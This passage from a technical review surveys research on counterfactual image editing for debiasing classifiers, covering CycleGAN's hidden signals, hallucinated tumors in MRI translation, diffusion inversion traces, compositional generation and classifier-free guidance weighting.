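The closest direct test comes from brain imaging. MRI scans from different hospitals differ in appearance, and researchers "harmonize" them by translating all scans into the style of one site. The site is the target factor, and the patient's anatomy should stay the same. Researchers usually check the result by training a classifier to recognize the site from unedited scans, then applying it to the translated ones. If the classifier fails, they conclude that the site information is gone.

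*Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (Islam, García Cuenco and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to 1,112 scans from 17 sites, with New York University as the target style. Classifiers trained on unedited scans identified the site with 92% accuracy, averaged over sites. Their accuracy fell to between 33% and 45% on scans edited by CycleGAN, a diffusion model or histogram matching, which simply adjusts brightness values. By the usual standard, all three edits had largely worked. But new classifiers trained on the translated scans identified the original site 87 to 91% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

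This is close to counterfactual augmentation, where the classifier also learns from the edited images. It confirms that an old factor can remain detectable after an edit that defeats a fixed classifier. In the same study, just blurring the scans brought one fixed classifier down from 95% to 7%, even though this moved their brightness values away from the target style.

The result doesn't confirm that CycleGAN's hidden code was responsible. Some of the accuracy came from head shape, which the translation was supposed to preserve, and the site could be identified from outlines alone 73 to 86% of the time. After the researchers removed the skull and scalp, the new classifiers still clearly outperformed the old ones. So did classifiers given only the number of times each brightness value occurred, so some of the site information was in overall brightness rather than a fine pattern. The site could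 also be identified from the outputs of histogram matching, which has no cycle loss. The study tested only 90 patients, with one slice each, and most of the translation methods were the researchers' own untuned versions.

*Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) avoids much of the head-shape problem by using a "travelling heads" dataset, in which the same volunteers are scanned on several scanners. A site classifier trained on the unedited scans reached 79% accuracy. After translation by HACA3, an established harmonization network, a newly trained classifier still reached 78%. With two other methods, accuracy was 42% and 45%, so how much site information survives depends heavily on the translation method.

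### Filtering out the hidden signal

The signal that Chu and colleagues found was faint and fine-grained, so a filter that removes fine detail should destroy it. Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Focus on Content not Noise*, using microscope images of cell nuclei. To make training data for a network that outlines nuclei, they drew random ellipses as masks and had CycleGAN turn each mask into a realistic image. In one severe case, the image showed a single nucleus, but the second generator rebuilt a mask full of nuclei from it almost perfectly. A network trained on such a pair would learn to outline nuclei that are not in the image.

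Their filter uses the discrete cosine transform, the basis of JPEG compression, to split an image into coarse and fine wave patterns. The filter then sets the finest half to zero. They applied it only to images used for the cycle loss, so that a code in the fine detail could no longer help the reconstruction. The discriminators still received unfiltered images.

They then trained an outlining network on the generated data and tested it on real images. The table gives averages over three generated datasets, in percent. Precision is the share of outlined nuclei that are real, recall is the share of real nuclei that the network found, and F1 combines the two. An outline counts as a match if its overlap with the true outline is at least 50% of their combined area, or 75% in the last column.

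| Version of CycleGAN | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.3 | 63.7 | 68.6 | 43.3 |
| Frequency filter | 94.0 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 67.4 |
| Denoising network in place of the filter | 92.3 | 62.8 | 74.7 | 62.4 |
| Random noise in place of the filter | 87.0 | 39.8 | 50.3 | 44.5 |

At the looser threshold, the filter improved only precision. This fits the explanation, because a network trained on labels for absent nuclei learns to report nuclei that aren't there. Random noise made CycleGAN's training unstable, and its results varied enormously between runs.

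On a second, more uniform set of images, the filter raised F1 only from 92.1% to 94.1%. Utz and colleagues think that simpler images lead to less hiding. Chu and colleagues had also attributed hiding to a difference in how much information the two kinds of image contain. *Standardized CycleGAN training for unsupervised stain adaptation in invasive carcinoma classification* (2023) argues on the same grounds that hiding is much milder between tissue slides that differ only in how laboratories stained them. This argument may not extend to backgrounds. A forest and a lake may be equally detailed, but no particular forest corresponds to a particular lake, so F can restore the old scene only if it is stored somewhere.

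For the same reason, a filter might backfire when the task is to replace a background. The translation in the nuclei experiment was supposed to preserve the content of the mask, but replacing the background of a warbler photo is supposed to remove the forest. If the filter stops G from hiding the forest in the new image, the cycle loss favors leaving visible pieces of it, which would make a hidden failure obvious. This is a prediction from the form of the loss, and the nuclei experiment doesn't test it.

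### Tumors that follow the target set

Hiding the old image also makes the cycle loss less effective at protecting class-relevant content, because F can restore a warbler that G has turned into a gull. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) measured how far the discriminator then shifts the content toward the target set. They trained networks on simulated scans to translate between two types of brain MRI, FLAIR and T1. These included eleven CycleGAN models. Half of the FLAIR training scans for each model showed tumors, while the share of T1 training scans with tumors rose from 0% for the first model to 100% for the last, in steps of ten points.

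The researchers then translated 300 new scans, 53% of which had tumors, and had a classifier diagnose the results in place of a doctor. The share of tumor diagnoses rose with the proportion of tumors in the target set, whereas it would have been the same for all eleven models if translation had preserved the tumors. The model whose T1 scans were all healthy erased tumors, and the model whose T1 scans all had tumors added them to healthy brains. When every real T1 scan is healthy, the discriminator can use a tumor in a translated scan to identify the scan as fake, so G lowers its loss by removing the tumor.

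Cohen and colleagues ran the same eleven settings with two other losses. One was a conditional adversarial loss, whose discriminator receives the source scan along with the translation. The other was a purely pixel-wise loss, the average difference between the translation and the real T1 scan of the same slice. The pixel-wise loss was affected least, because a tumor added to a healthy brain increases the error no matter how many other patients have tumors. The clear exception was the model trained without any tumors, which made large errors on scans that had them. The model trained only on tumor scans still translated healthy brains well, probably because a scan with a tumor also contains plenty of healthy tissue.

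The comparison between losses isn't entirely fair to CycleGAN, because the other two networks trained on matched pairs of scans. Their source and target sets always had the same share of tumors, unlike CycleGAN's, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of pairing. The diagnosing classifier was only 80% accurate, but its errors are unlikely to explain the steady trend across the eleven CycleGAN models, since the same classifier was used for all of them. It may even have missed some changes to the tumors, which visibly shrank or grew in some scans that it diagnosed correctly every time.

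Wu and colleagues repeated the test on newer scans with a stricter design. All the source scans were healthy, 60% of the target scans had tumors, and all 335 test scans were healthy, so every tumor in the output was false. Counted by instance, the false-positive rate was 22.7% for CycleGAN and between 21.8% and 41.2% for four other translation networks. One of these, CUT, has no cycle loss and had a rate of 23.0%, which suggests that training the output to match the target set is enough to produce false tumors.

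Wu and colleagues' own network, StegoGAN, lowered the rate to 4.2%. It has a separate channel for features of the target images that have no counterpart in the source, such as tumors. It also adds noise to the pixels to destroy any code hidden there. During training, the generator that makes target images receives those features through the channel, so it is less likely to learn to invent them.

Cohen and colleagues meant their warning for people who interpret translated scans, and said they did not want to discourage using such scans to train classifiers. But a training set that keeps the original labels would still label a brain with an erased tumor as a tumor case. The pixel-wise loss cannot solve the problem for bird images, because it would require a photograph of the same gull in a forest, and none exists. One could train a separate translator for each class, so that the discriminator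 would no longer reward changing the bird. However, the waterbird translator would have only the 56 land images in the minority group to train on.

### Diffusion and flow models

Most current image editors use diffusion models or *flow matching*, a related method that learns a smooth path from one distribution of images to another, instead of CycleGAN. In their standard forms, these models have neither a discriminator nor a cycle loss, but they can still retain the old image.

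Many diffusion editors begin with *inversion*, which runs the noise-removal process backward to estimate the noise that would have produced a given photograph. The editor then removes the noise again under a new prompt. The estimate should look like pure random noise, but Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, found traces of the photograph in it. The strongest correlations between nearby pixels in the estimated noise averaged 0.16 for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.50 for DeepFloyd IF, compared with about 0.04 in true noise, and the rough outlines of objects were visible. The errors were largest in smooth areas such as sky and sea, so an editor of this type may have particular trouble removing the lake behind a gull.

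Staniszewski and colleagues tested how estimating an image's noise by inversion affects edits. They generated their own source images, so they knew the true noise behind each one, and made every edit twice, once from the true noise and once from the estimate. With DeepFloyd IF, edits from the estimate resembled the source image more (a similarity score of 0.42 instead of 0.34) and matched the new prompt slightly less well (0.614 instead of 0.649). Replacing the first 4% of the inversion steps with random noise removed most of the difference. They saw similar patterns in flow-matching models.

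These traces come from approximation errors in the inversion. Diffusion training does not reward making them decodable, so they probably encode the old image less well than CycleGAN's traces do. The researchers measured overall resemblance and did not train a classifier to recover the old background. The closest evidence that such a classifier might succeed comes from Islam and colleagues, whose diffusion outputs still allowed newly trained classifiers to identify the hospital.

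Current models can also alter content that should stay. *Benchmarking GANs, Diffusion Models, and Flow Matching for T1w-to-T2w MRI Translation* (Moschetto, Puglisi and colleagues, 2025) trained several models with the same basic architecture on paired scans of healthy adults, then examined their results on two people with white matter lesions (small areas of damaged tissue). The flow-matching models sometimes removed the lesions, while Pix2Pix, an older adversarial network, reproduced them accurately. Pix2Pix is trained with a pixel-wise loss that has a weight of 100, so its success is consistent with the results of Cohen and colleagues, but two cases judged by eye are weak evidence.

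*Regression is all you need for medical image translation* (Rassmann, Kügler and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying trade-off. A diffusion model draws one sample from the images that could plausibly go with the source, and it invents any details the source leaves open. A network trained with a pixel-wise loss approximates the average of the plausible images, which is blurrier but contains less invented detail. On four medical datasets, diffusion sampling had no systematic advantage over averaging, and much of its extra realism was imitated scanner noise. Averaging won't work for a new background, though, because the average of all the forests that could stand behind a gull is a green blur. The editor therefore has to invent a forest without adding invented detail to the bird.

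## Controlled experiments: generators trained on planted correlations

A generator used to put a forest behind a gull has usually been trained on the same biased photographs as the classifier it is meant to help. To measure how much of the bias carries over, experimenters plant a correlation of known strength in a dataset and train a generator on it. They add the generator's images to the training set, train a classifier on the mixture, and test it on images without the correlation. The baseline is a classifier trained in the ordinary way on the biased images alone. The outcome depends heavily on how many exceptions to the correlation the generator's training data contained.

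### Colored digits, hair color and smiles

Reddy and colleagues followed their theory with tests on three sets of handwritten digits and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. In the simplest digit set, each digit has its own color in about 95% of the training images. This link scores 4.04 out of a possible 4.61 on their measure of confounding. The second set also links the background color to the digit, and the third uses textures instead of colors. The test digits appear in all combinations.

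Two experiments used images from CelebA. The data for a hair-color classifier contained 60,000 non-blond men, 20,000 blond men, 10,000 non-blond women and 20,000 blond women. For a smile classifier, 86% of the training images showed unsmiling men or smiling women, while 89% of the test images showed smiling men or unsmiling women.

The table gives accuracy on the test images, in percent. The "clean part" is the portion of the training data without the planted correlation.

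| Training method | Colored digits | Colored digits and backgrounds | Textured digits | Hair color | Smiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.8 | 50.1 | 41.8 | 91.2 | 80.9 |
| Clean part only | 64.9 | 48.9 | 44.0 | 83.0 | 88.5 |
| All data, clean part repeated | 75.4 | 57.4 | 45.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Counterfactual generative network | 42.2 | 47.5 | 43.8 | 72.9 | 74.5 |
| CycleGAN | 68.8 | 46.3 | 34.7 | 90.5 | 82.4 |
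| Conditional GAN | 61.3 | 41.0 | 17.5 | 90.8 | 80.1 |
| Conditional autoencoder | 69.3 | 51.6 | 31.9 | 91.3 | 81.7 |
| Conditional diffusion model | 80.3 | 73.8 | 62.7 | 94.7 | 87.4 |

Most of the generators barely improved accuracy on the digits or lowered it. Sauer and Geiger's counterfactual generative network cut accuracy on the colored digits from 69.8% to 42.2%. Reddy and colleagues observed that it lost the shape of very thin digits, which is the feature that identifies the class. The conditional diffusion model was the clear exception, raising accuracy by more than 10 points on the colored digits and more than 20 on each of the harder sets.

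The conditional generators were trained only on the clean part of the data, which is roughly one image in twenty in the colored digits. Someone who knew about the correlation had therefore already removed it from the training data, so the results don't show that a diffusion model can undo a planted bias.

The fair comparison for the diffusion model is a classifier trained on the same clean images without a generator. Repeating those images until they matched the original dataset in number gave 75.4% on the colored digits, and the diffusion model added 5 points. It added 16 and 17 points on the harder digit sets, but only 2 on hair color. On smiles, training on the clean part alone beat the diffusion model by about a point, which Reddy and colleagues attribute to a larger clean part, with at least 3,000 images of each combination. A good generator can apparently improve a classifier more than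 copying a small balanced sample does, which is useful but different from breaking a correlation the generator has learned.

The type of generator also matters. The conditional GAN had the same clean images as the diffusion model, but the classifier scored only 17.5% on textured digits with the GAN's images, where guessing would score 10%.

The supposedly clean part of the digit sets also contained a correlation between digit and thickness. Every training digit from 0 to 4 was thin and every one from 5 to 9 was thick, while the test digits could be either. No generator could learn from these images what a thick 3 looks like, which may have lowered every score in the digit columns.

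### Edits guided by a biased classifier

A generator can also pick up the bias from another network that supervises it. Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, placed a black dot in the center of chest X-rays from a pneumonia dataset. The dot was on 5,413 of the 6,939 images of sick patients but on only 883 of the 8,851 images of healthy ones. They trained a classifier to recognize pneumonia and froze it. They then used it to supervise a CycleGAN that turned images of sick patients into images of healthy ones and vice versa, requiring the classifier to assign each generated image to the requested class.

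The purpose was to explain the classifier, since the difference between an original and its edited version shows what the classifier relies on. A separate network d, trained to detect the dot, measured whether the edit had changed it:

score = |d(x) − d(x*)|

Here x is the original image and x* is the edited image. The score is near 0 if the edit leaves the dot unchanged and near 1 if it adds or removes the dot.

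With an ordinarily trained classifier, the average score was 0.80. Edits meant to remove the pneumonia mostly removed the dot and left the lungs largely unchanged. With a classifier trained by group DRO, which minimizes the error on the worst-performing group instead of the average error, the score fell to 0.12, and the edits changed the lungs. The pattern was similar on a second dataset with real medical devices instead of the dot, where the scores were 0.76 and 0.22.

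Kumar and colleagues found that the usual quality scores hardly distinguished the two sets of edits. On the dot images, structural similarity to the original was 98.0% for one set and 98.4% for the other, and both sets changed the supervising classifier's prediction almost completely. An edit that removes a small dot scores very well on both measures.

Both versions of CycleGAN had the same training images and the same kind of discriminators, so the classifier must account for most of the difference. This is the risk raised earlier about AttGAN's attribute classifier. The remedy relies on group DRO, which requires labels for which images have the dot, and a team that doesn't know about the dot can't supply them.

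Kumar and colleagues did not train a classifier on the edited images. If someone did, an image of a sick patient whose dot had disappeared would be labeled "healthy" even though the pneumonia was still visible. Such images would teach the classifier that cloudy lungs without a dot are normal, which would make it rely more on the dot.

### Three ways to set the other variables

When a user changes one variable, for example by asking for a forest behind a gull, a generator also needs values for all the others. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) compares three ways to choose those values.

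- Holding the other variables fixed keeps the gull, but also keeps the bright coastal light.
- Following statistical association draws new values from whatever usually accompanies a forest. Since nearly all the land images in Waterbirds show landbirds, the gull would probably become one.
- Following a causal graph updates only what the background influences, such as the light, and leaves the bird alone.

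They built all three into the same type of image model, an autoencoder that redraws an image from a code and a list of variables, as AttGAN does.

The first tests used handwritten digits with five variables: the digit, its thickness, its brightness, its color and the background color. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote four causal graphs, generated a dataset from each, and trained each of the three versions on each dataset, for twelve models in total. They edited one variable at a time and measured the others in the edited image, using either predictors trained on unbiased images or standard measuring tools. Because they had written the rules that generated the data, they could compute how probable each measurement was under the true graph. The table shows the logarithm of that probability for the graph in which the digit influences both colors. Values closer to zero are better.

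| Variable edited | Variable measured | Correct behavior | Held fixed | Association | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Digit color | Changes | −2.56 | −1.52 | −1.51 |
| Digit | Background color | Changes | −2.55 | −1.75 | −1.72 |
| Digit color | Background color | Stays | −1.15 | −2.12 | −1.14 |
| Background color | Digit color | Stays | −1.04 | −2.72 | −1.04 |

Holding the other variables fixed failed when the edited variable had effects, because those effects should have changed too. The associational method failed when the edited variable was itself an effect, because the method then changed its cause as well. This second error is the dangerous one for removing spurious features, because the cause can be the class. When the user changed only a color, the associational method also shifted the probability of the digit, which is the class, by about 0.17. The other two methods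 cannot make this error in their list of variables, since they never update a cause.

The causal version did well on all four graphs, but it was given the correct graph each time. To test a wrong graph, Ibrahim and colleagues took a dataset in which thickness influences brightness and brightness influences color, and reversed the arrows in the model. An edit to brightness should change the color but not the thickness. Holding the other variables fixed scored −2.19 on thickness and −5.93 on color, while association scored −5.25 and −3.91. The causal model with reversed arrows matched the worse of the two methods on every comparison, presumably because it altered the thickness and left the color unchanged. Few people would get every arrow backward, but the test shows that the causal model's advantage depends on a correct graph. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest one of the simpler methods for anyone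 unsure of the graph.

### A planted link between sex and disease

The same researchers then used about 187,000 images from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. The disease was pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In their graph, age influences effusion, and both influence lung volume. The generator could also set the patient's sex, but no arrow connected sex to the other variables.

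They first checked whether the edits changed only what they should. Adding or removing fluid should not change the patient's age. After these edits, a separate predictor's age estimates from the images were off by an average of 3.5 years when the model held age fixed, 3.8 with the causal graph and 9.7 with association. Edits to lung size should not have changed the disease, but they flipped it in about 31% of images even with the causal graph, and in 56% with association. A graph controls the variables that go into the image model, but the model can still mix up lung size and fluid when it generates the image.

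Ibrahim and colleagues planted the bias by selecting images so that sex correlated with effusion. At the 95% level, 95% of the men were healthy and 95% of the women had an effusion. They trained the generators on this biased set and made one synthetic image for each real one, with the proportions reversed. Some versions edited real X-rays, while others generated new ones. The researchers then trained an effusion classifier on both the real and synthetic images and tested it on the original, unbiased test set.

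The measure was AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Random guessing gives 50%. The table shows the results when the generators had access to all the labels, averaged over three training runs.

| Planted bias | No augmentation | Six augmented versions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 91.4 | 91.0 to 92.0 |
| 80% | 86.4 | 87.2 to 88.0 |
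| 90% | 85.1 | 83.5 to 86.7 |
| 95% | 81.8 | 82.2 to 84.3 |

At 95% bias, every version helped a little. The planted link had lowered the classifier's score by 9.6 points, and the best version, edited X-rays with the causal graph, recovered 2.5 of them. At 90% bias, three of the six versions scored slightly below no augmentation, although Ibrahim and colleagues write that augmentation helps at all levels of bias. Some of these differences are too small to mean much.

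At 100% bias, when every man was healthy and every woman was sick, the classifier without augmentation scored 50.3. Adding generated X-rays raised the score to only 51.1–51.8, depending on the method. This is the case from the theory in which the photographs give no way to tell a faithful generator from a crossed one. At 95% bias, the 5% of real exceptions raised the score without augmentation by more than 30 points, and the generators then added at most 2.5.

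The gains were larger when labels were scarce. With only 10% of the labels and 95% bias, the score rose from 75.5 to 80.6 with new images from the associational method, and to 77.4 when the generator held the other variables fixed. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that knowing how age, effusion and lung volume go together makes up for some of the missing labels. New images also tended to work better than edited ones in this setting. The edited X-rays were more realistic, but each stayed close to its original, so they added less variety.

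Averaged over all settings, new images scored about the same with association (82.2) as with the causal graph (82.3). The difference appears only in age, which nobody was trying to balance. In CheXpert, patients with an effusion have a mean age of 63.1, compared with 58.7 for those without. Suppose the generator turns an older patient with an effusion into a healthy one. If age stays fixed, the training set gains an older healthy patient, which weakens the link between age and disease. The associational method instead draws a new age from those typical of healthy patients, so it tends to produce a younger one. When it adds disease, it makes the patient older. The synthetic set ended up with many young healthy patients and many old sick ones, so balancing the disease between the sexes in this way strengthened its link with age.

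To test the consequences, Ibrahim and colleagues trained classifiers on biased CheXpert data with 10% of the labels. They then used MIMIC, a separate X-ray collection, to measure fairness as the difference in AUC between the age groups where each classifier did best and worst. Without augmentation, the gap was 8.7 points. Adding generated images reduced it to 5.5 points when age stayed fixed, 5.2 with the causal graph and 7.0 with association. Association therefore narrowed the gap about half as much as the other two methods did.

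### Combinations that never occur

Despite the near-failure at 100% bias, diffusion models sometimes produce combinations of features that are missing from their training data. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on images whose features were fully correlated. In one set of simple colored shapes, color, shape, size and orientation all changed together, so a heart always had the same color. The trained model still generated hearts in other colors. A model trained on faces in which age, gender and ethnicity were linked generated girls, although the training set had none.

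Scimeca and colleagues counted the new combinations with a nearly perfect classifier trained on every combination of the colored shapes. Early in its training, the diffusion model produced many new combinations, but the images were poor. In a middle stage that they call "originative", the images were recognizable and some combinations were still new. With further training, the model reproduced the data almost perfectly and new combinations became rare. The middle stage ran from roughly 10 to 100 passes through the data for the shapes, and from 450 to 800 for the first set of faces. For CelebA, it began at about 1,000 passes and lasted until training ended at 1,200.

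They trained 100 classifiers together on the real, correlated images and rewarded them for disagreeing with one another on 3,000 unlabeled generated images. Classifiers that agree on every real image can disagree on the generated ones only if some use a different feature from the others.

Without the reward, all 100 classifiers relied on the easiest feature: color for the shapes, ethnicity for the first set of faces and pale skin for CelebA. With the reward, up to 11% of classifiers switched to another feature on the shapes, 23% on the first set of faces and 9% on CelebA. With real images of the missing combinations, up to 16%, 38% and 14% switched. At least three quarters of the classifiers still used the shortcut in every version with generated images, although the paper's abstract describes the method as sufficient to remove dependence on shortcuts. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell,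 from 100% to about 78% in the versions that worked best on the shapes.

The finding is evidence against the idea that a generator can only repeat its data, but it is of limited help in making counterfactual images. The new combinations appear by chance, so an engineer who wants an image of a warbler over the sea cannot request one and cannot rely on a label to confirm which bird an image shows.

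*How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (2025) may explain why the novelty fades with training. It reports that diffusion models learn local patterns first and learn how distant parts fit together only with more data or longer training. A half-trained model may be able to draw hearts and colors before it has learned which color goes with hearts. If so, the new combinations result from incomplete learning, and the training that sharpens the images also teaches the model the correlation.

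Later tests show how much a generator's accuracy depends on which combinations are missing from its training data. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025) trained a diffusion model on small pictures of circles with three attributes: a light or dark background, a blue or red circle, and a large or small size. The model saw 50,000 images of each of four combinations: one basic picture and three others that each differed from it in a single attribute. It drew the remaining four combinations accurately. However, its training data included examples of each attribute changing alone, which Scimeca and colleagues' data did not.

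Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, varied the number of combinations more systematically. They trained small diffusion models from scratch on drawings of colored shapes, then asked for pairs of shape and color that had been left out of training. With about 15,000 training images each time, accuracy on the unseen pairs was about 40% when each shape had appeared in two colors on average, between 59% and 100% with four colors, and 100% with six or more. Adding more images of the same pairs did not consistently improve accuracy, so the number of images poorly predicts whether a generator can separate two features. A fully correlated set, with one color per shape, is below the lowest level they tested.

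Colors are also an easy case. When Sethi and colleagues trained models on a quarter of the combinations of shape and position, the models got the shape right in only 13% of the unseen combinations. Training on three quarters raised this to 100%. When they combined shape with the number of objects, shape accuracy on unseen combinations stayed near 10% however many combinations they trained on, largely because the objects touched and merged. All these models were right at least 99% of the time on combinations from the training set, so testing only those would have missed the failures. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports a similar decline in scenes with several objects as more combinations are left out of training, and finds that larger datasets help little.

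A diffusion model can reliably generate combinations that are rare in its training data yet fail when combinations are missing. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, trained diffusion models on colored digits and checked how often the images matched the requested digit and color. The images matched 99.98% of the time when every pair was equally common in training, and also when every pair occurred but some were much rarer than others. When some pairs were missing, the figure fell to 33.1%. With training on CelebA faces that included no smiling men, only 2.5% of requests for a smiling man succeeded.

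One way around a missing pair is to combine two separate requests. A diffusion model learns a *score*, the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more probable. For a waterbird on land, a program can add the score for "waterbird" to the score for "land" and subtract the score for images in general:

∇log p(x | waterbird, land) = ∇log p(x | waterbird) + ∇log p(x | land) − ∇log p(x)

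Combining separate requests for a bird and a background works if the two are independent given the image and also independent in the world. But a model trained on gulls on lakes learns the lake as part of "waterbird". On the digits with missing pairs, combining requests gave the correct result only 7.4% of the time, less often than requesting the pair directly.

In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) separate two sources of error in this procedure. The first would remain even if the model had learned every score perfectly, because adding the scores is exact for finished images but not for the noisy intermediate ones. For example, an equal blend of two bell curves with variances of 0.1 and 10 should have a variance of about 0.2, but a standard sampling method gives 1. Newer methods correct much of this error. The second error comes from the learned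 scores. A waterbird on land is improbable under both "waterbird" and "land" as the model learned them, so the program uses each score in a region where the model had almost no training examples. They found that the second error is often the larger one, and that correcting the first can make it worse. They conjecture that in some settings no change to the sampling procedure can fix an ordinary diffusion model efficiently, which would leave only changes to its training or its data.

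Gaudi and colleagues propose adding a penalty during training whenever the score for a pair of features differs from the sum of their separate scores. This builds in the assumption that the two features vary independently, which the model cannot learn from the biased images. On the digits with missing pairs, the penalty raised the success rate of combined requests from 7.4% to 52.4%. For direct requests for smiling men, the rate rose only from 2.5% to 8.6%.

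*Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) extends the experiment to a classifier. An ordinary diffusion model trained on CelebA without blond women produced the requested attributes in 41% of images, and some of the "blond women" had beards. When the training data included blond women, the figure was 97%. The penalty raised the figure for the model trained without them from 41% to 85%.

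The researchers then generated 20,000 faces from each model, divided equally among the four combinations of hair and gender, and trained hair-color classifiers on these faces alone. On real test images, worst-group accuracy was 55.8% with the ordinary diffusion model and 80.7% with the penalty. They write that the ordinary model's images did not improve the classifier, but their table lists a worst-group accuracy of only 4.0% for ordinary training on the real, biased photographs. Even a generator that got most requests wrong seems to have helped a great deal, though the size of the benefit is uncertain because the 4.0% comes from another paper's experiments and may reflect other differences in training. The best method in the table that used only real photographs reached 73.3%, so training a classifier designed for missing combinations still worked better than using the ordinary generator's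 images.

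## Measurements of edited images: did the right thing change, and only that

Gaudi and colleagues generated each face from scratch, so they could score their generator by checking for the requested hair and gender. An edited photograph must show the requested change and also match the original in everything else. No photograph of the correct edit exists for comparison, so researchers test for properties that any correct edit would have, or use a predictor or a person to judge the result.

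### Three tests that need no correct answer

*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard tests. Let F(x, a, a′) be the image an editor makes from a photograph x when a list of variables, such as bird and background, changes from a to a′.

*Composition* means that an edit that changes nothing should return the photograph. The error is the distance d between the two images:

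composition error = d(x, F(x, a, a))

*Reversibility* means that undoing an edit should restore the photograph, for example when the gull moves from the lake to land and back again:

reversibility error = d(x, F(F(x, a, a′), a′, a))

*Effectiveness* means that the edited variable takes its new value. Measuring it requires a predictor Pₖ that reads variable k from an image, and a measure Lₖ of how far the reading is from the requested value:

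effectiveness error = Lₖ(a′ₖ, Pₖ(F(x, a, a′)))

The list a′ also contains the variables that should stay the same, so applying this formula to the bird shows whether a background edit damaged it. Monteiro and colleagues score each variable separately. They also repeatedly apply the empty edit, or an edit and its reversal, so that small corruptions build up. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a stricter form of composition, in which making two changes one after the other should give the same image as making both at once.

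According to *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023), these three properties are necessary and sufficient for counterfactuals in any causal model. But counterfactuals from a wrong causal model have them too. The table shows how four imaginary editors would score if the predictors were perfect.

| What the editor does when asked to move a gull from a lake to land | Composition | Reversibility | Effectiveness | Effectiveness (bird) |
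|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the photograph unchanged | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Adds the land and turns the gull into a warbler, but restores the gull with the lake | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Adds the land and keeps the gull, but swaps pose and light in a way it can undo | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Adds the land and keeps the gull, but blurs the feathers whenever it redraws them | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

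*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that an editor that returns the photograph unchanged gets perfect scores on two of the three tests. Only the third, effectiveness, can detect a failed edit. The editor that swaps pose and light, which is the rotating generator from the theory section, passes all three tests because it follows its own consistent causal model and no predictor measures pose or light.

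None of the tests examines the training set as a whole. If an editor puts warblers on forest ponds while the real gulls are on open sea, a background predictor will classify both backgrounds as water and miss the difference. A faint seam around each edited bird would barely change a distance averaged over all pixels.

An editor could also score well on reversibility after visibly destroying the bird if it hid a copy of the original photograph in the edited image, as CycleGAN did in its maps. The risk arises because the reversibility formula is nearly the same as CycleGAN's cycle loss. This is an inference, since the map experiment did not compare editors on reversibility.

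### Why one guidance weight strengthens everything

Diffusion models often follow a request too weakly, so most editors strengthen it with *classifier-free guidance*. During training, the condition (the list of attributes or the prompt) is sometimes blank, so the same network learns to predict the noise in an image with and without it. When making an image, the program combines the two predictions at every step:

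ε_guided = ε(xₜ, ∅) + ω [ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, ∅)]

Here xₜ is the noisy image, c is the condition, ∅ is the blank condition and ω is the guidance weight. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary prediction for the condition. A larger weight moves the prediction further in the direction the condition moved it.

In terms of probability, guidance steers toward images in proportion to p(xₜ) p(c | xₜ)^ω. Suppose the condition lists a bird and a background, and the two are independent given the image. Then p(c | xₜ) is a product of two terms, and the whole expression becomes

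p(xₜ) · p(bird | xₜ)^ω · p^ω

The user raised the weight ω to get a more convincing forest, but the same exponent applies to the bird. If one candidate image looks like a gull with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, the bird term favors the first by 1.5 to 1 at a weight of 1 and by 3.4 to 1 at a weight of 3. The higher weight therefore exaggerates the gull, although the user didn't ask for any change to the bird.

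Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, call this effect *attribute amplification*. They attribute it to the guidance itself, so it can occur even when the causal graph is correct. The group's earlier paper, *Mitigating Attribute Amplification in Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024), introduced the term and reported the effect in hierarchical autoencoders. These models can learn to ignore the condition, and one remedy is to fine-tune them with predictors that check whether each edited image has the requested attributes. But an objective that rewards confident predictions for every attribute is likely to exaggerate the unchanged attributes too.

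The 2026 paper compares the two kinds of model on chest X-rays, using the AUC of separate predictors. When the fine-tuned autoencoder changed a patient's sex, the AUC for sex rose by 7.4 points over the baseline, but the AUC for attributes that should have stayed the same also rose, by 9.0 points. The version proposed in 2024 reduced this unwanted rise to 5.7 points. For edits that changed the disease, it barely reduced the unwanted rise, from 5.1 points to 5.0.

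### Separate weights for separate attributes

The remedy that Xia and colleagues propose is to split the condition into two groups. The "affected" group contains the edited attribute and anything it causes, and the "invariant" group contains the rest. Each group gets its own weight:

ε_guided = ε(xₜ, ∅) + ω_aff [ε(xₜ, c_aff) − ε(xₜ, ∅)] + ω_inv [ε(xₜ, c_inv) − ε(xₜ, ∅)]

The program computes each bracket by blanking out the other group. This works on an already trained model if each attribute has its own block in the condition. Each step takes three runs of the network instead of two.

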